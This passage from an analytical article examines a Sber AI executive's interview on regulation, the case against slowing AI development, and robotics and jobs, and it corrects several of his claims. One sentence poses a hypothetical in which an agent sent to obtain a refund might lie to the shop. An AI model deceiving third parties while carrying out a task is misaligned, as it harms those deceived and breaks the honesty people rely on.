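His harshest claim is that large language models would never appear if their developers met every requirement of the European AI Act. He said that Europe makes special exceptions for companies such as the French developer Mistral, and suspected that the law's real purpose was to burden foreign competitors. But the Act doesn't exempt companies by name. It relaxes some duties for openly released models and keeps the heaviest ones for the most powerful models, wherever the developer is based. It also treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and requires data checks, documentation and human oversight, which are close to the protections Markov wanted for his loan applicant.

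Markov makes China's AI regulation sound milder than it is. The 2023 rules on generative AI, which he cites, make violations punishable under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion.

Members of Russia's AI Alliance, which Sber helped found, promise to follow shared standards. Markov said that state-accredited bodies of this kind could eventually license uses that need stricter control. Such bodies can change their rules faster than a parliament. However, the Post Office case suggests a weakness in relying on them, because the organization that made the mistake also resisted an audit. An injured customer needs someone outside the industry who can demand the records.

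Komarova then asked whose moral values developers should use to align AI, given that people disagree about what is good and just. Markov did not answer directly. He said many proposals for regulation were naive and asked readers to imagine a rule that Photoshop must make it impossible to draw anything illegal or offensive. With such a rule, he said, Photoshop would never have existed, and people can draw offensive pictures with a pencil anyway. He ended the interview by saying that people can use a hammer to build a house or break a skull, and that the choice is entirely theirs.

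Comparisons with tools work best for the systems Markov calls generative. A person using Photoshop decides on each change, whereas someone who hands a task to an agent leaves many of the intermediate decisions to it. Komarova was asking about those decisions. If a user tells an agent to get a refund, developers still have to decide whether it may lie to the shop.

### The case against slowing down

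Markov thinks regulators could themselves be a danger, because they might slow AI down. In the nineteenth century, he argues, someone who wanted to wipe out humanity had no means of doing it, and even exploding all the gunpowder in the world probably wouldn't have caused a global catastrophe. Nuclear weapons changed that, and biotechnology has since added to the danger. Human biology changes too slowly to keep up, and culture and institutions can only partly make up for this without better technical tools. He sees AI as such a tool because it extends what human minds can do. Deliberately holding it back, in his view, would be a "collective lobotomy" that left society without the intellectual means to deal with other disasters. He also says that humanity can't stop technical progress, and compares trying to do so to braking sharply at enormous speed.

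Markov is right that a risk analysis should include the losses caused by delay. But AI can also help people misuse the technologies that worry him, and he counts only its help with defense. He himself credits controls and safety rules with lowering the danger of nuclear weapons, which is an argument for restraint as well as ingenuity. Many people who want slower development have no objection to AI as such. In *Боязнь искусственного интеллекта* ("Fear of Artificial Intelligence"), an overview for the Russian nonprofit Teplitsa, Fyodorova (2024) notes that skeptics often have nothing against the technology or work done with it.

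The best-known proposal for a delay was the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause. It asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, and its signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to AK&M's *I. Musk called for suspending the development of AI systems* (2023). The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people signed but that the letter failed to secure a pause. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" among technology companies.

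Markov doesn't mention the letter in the interview, and his argument is stronger against a permanent halt than against a six-month delay. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, and advanced AI would remove that risk entirely. A six-month delay would then add about 0.05 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the extra time for testing lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that, the delay would reduce the overall risk. These numbers are invented, but Markov needs a comparison like this to show that slowing down is the greater danger. The letter's failure does support him on one point, since competing companies rarely stop voluntarily, though governments might still be able to make them stop.

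There is no record of a public debate between Markov and a supporter of a pause, and the objections to his views on risk are general arguments that were not addressed to him.

### Robots and jobs

Asked which field AI would change most in the next three to five years, Markov chose robotics. He cited the arrival of vision-language-action models, which connect what a robot sees and what someone tells it with the movements it should make. Sber has since presented its own model, GreenWAM, which produces commands for a robot and predicts how its surroundings will change (CNews, *Сбербанк представил модель GreenWAM, которая управляет роботами и предсказывает изменения окружающего мира*, 2026). The launch, a year after the interview, fits his prediction, but it is little evidence of how soon robots will do useful work outside a laboratory.

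Komarova asked whether this meant production without people. Markov said no, because people would still set tasks, supervise the systems, improve them and adjust production plans. He said the compass and the camera had not ended art, and new tools would let people leave low-level tasks to machines and work at a more abstract level.

Some people will remain, but any given worker may not be among them. In two examples from Markov's 2018 lecture, technology reduces the need for helpers while the role of the expert or the patient stays the same. He said the da Vinci surgical system lets a surgeon perform alone an operation that would normally require many assistants. He also described ROBEAR, a robot built by Japanese engineers to lift and carry patients, and attributed the interest in such machines to the high cost of even the most junior medical staff in Japan. Khomyakov also expected widespread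 unemployment, particularly among less qualified people and those who do routine work.

Markov's answer to such changes is education. He thinks a degree will lose much of its value only if universities stay as they are, and that workers now most need the ability to keep learning. He would rather teach students to use generative AI well than ban it, and recalls a mathematics teacher who told his class that they wouldn't always have a calculator in their pockets. His team helps Sber retrain staff through its corporate university. In www1.ru's *The most sought-after AI specialists were named at Sberbank* (2026), his colleague Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's board, said that employers now look for more than basic skill with neural networks. He expects the most demand for people who combine AI with knowledge of a field such as construction, medicine or logistics and take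 responsibility for measurable results. A laid-off surgical assistant may have the medical knowledge, but a course in using AI will help only if a hospital has a job for them.
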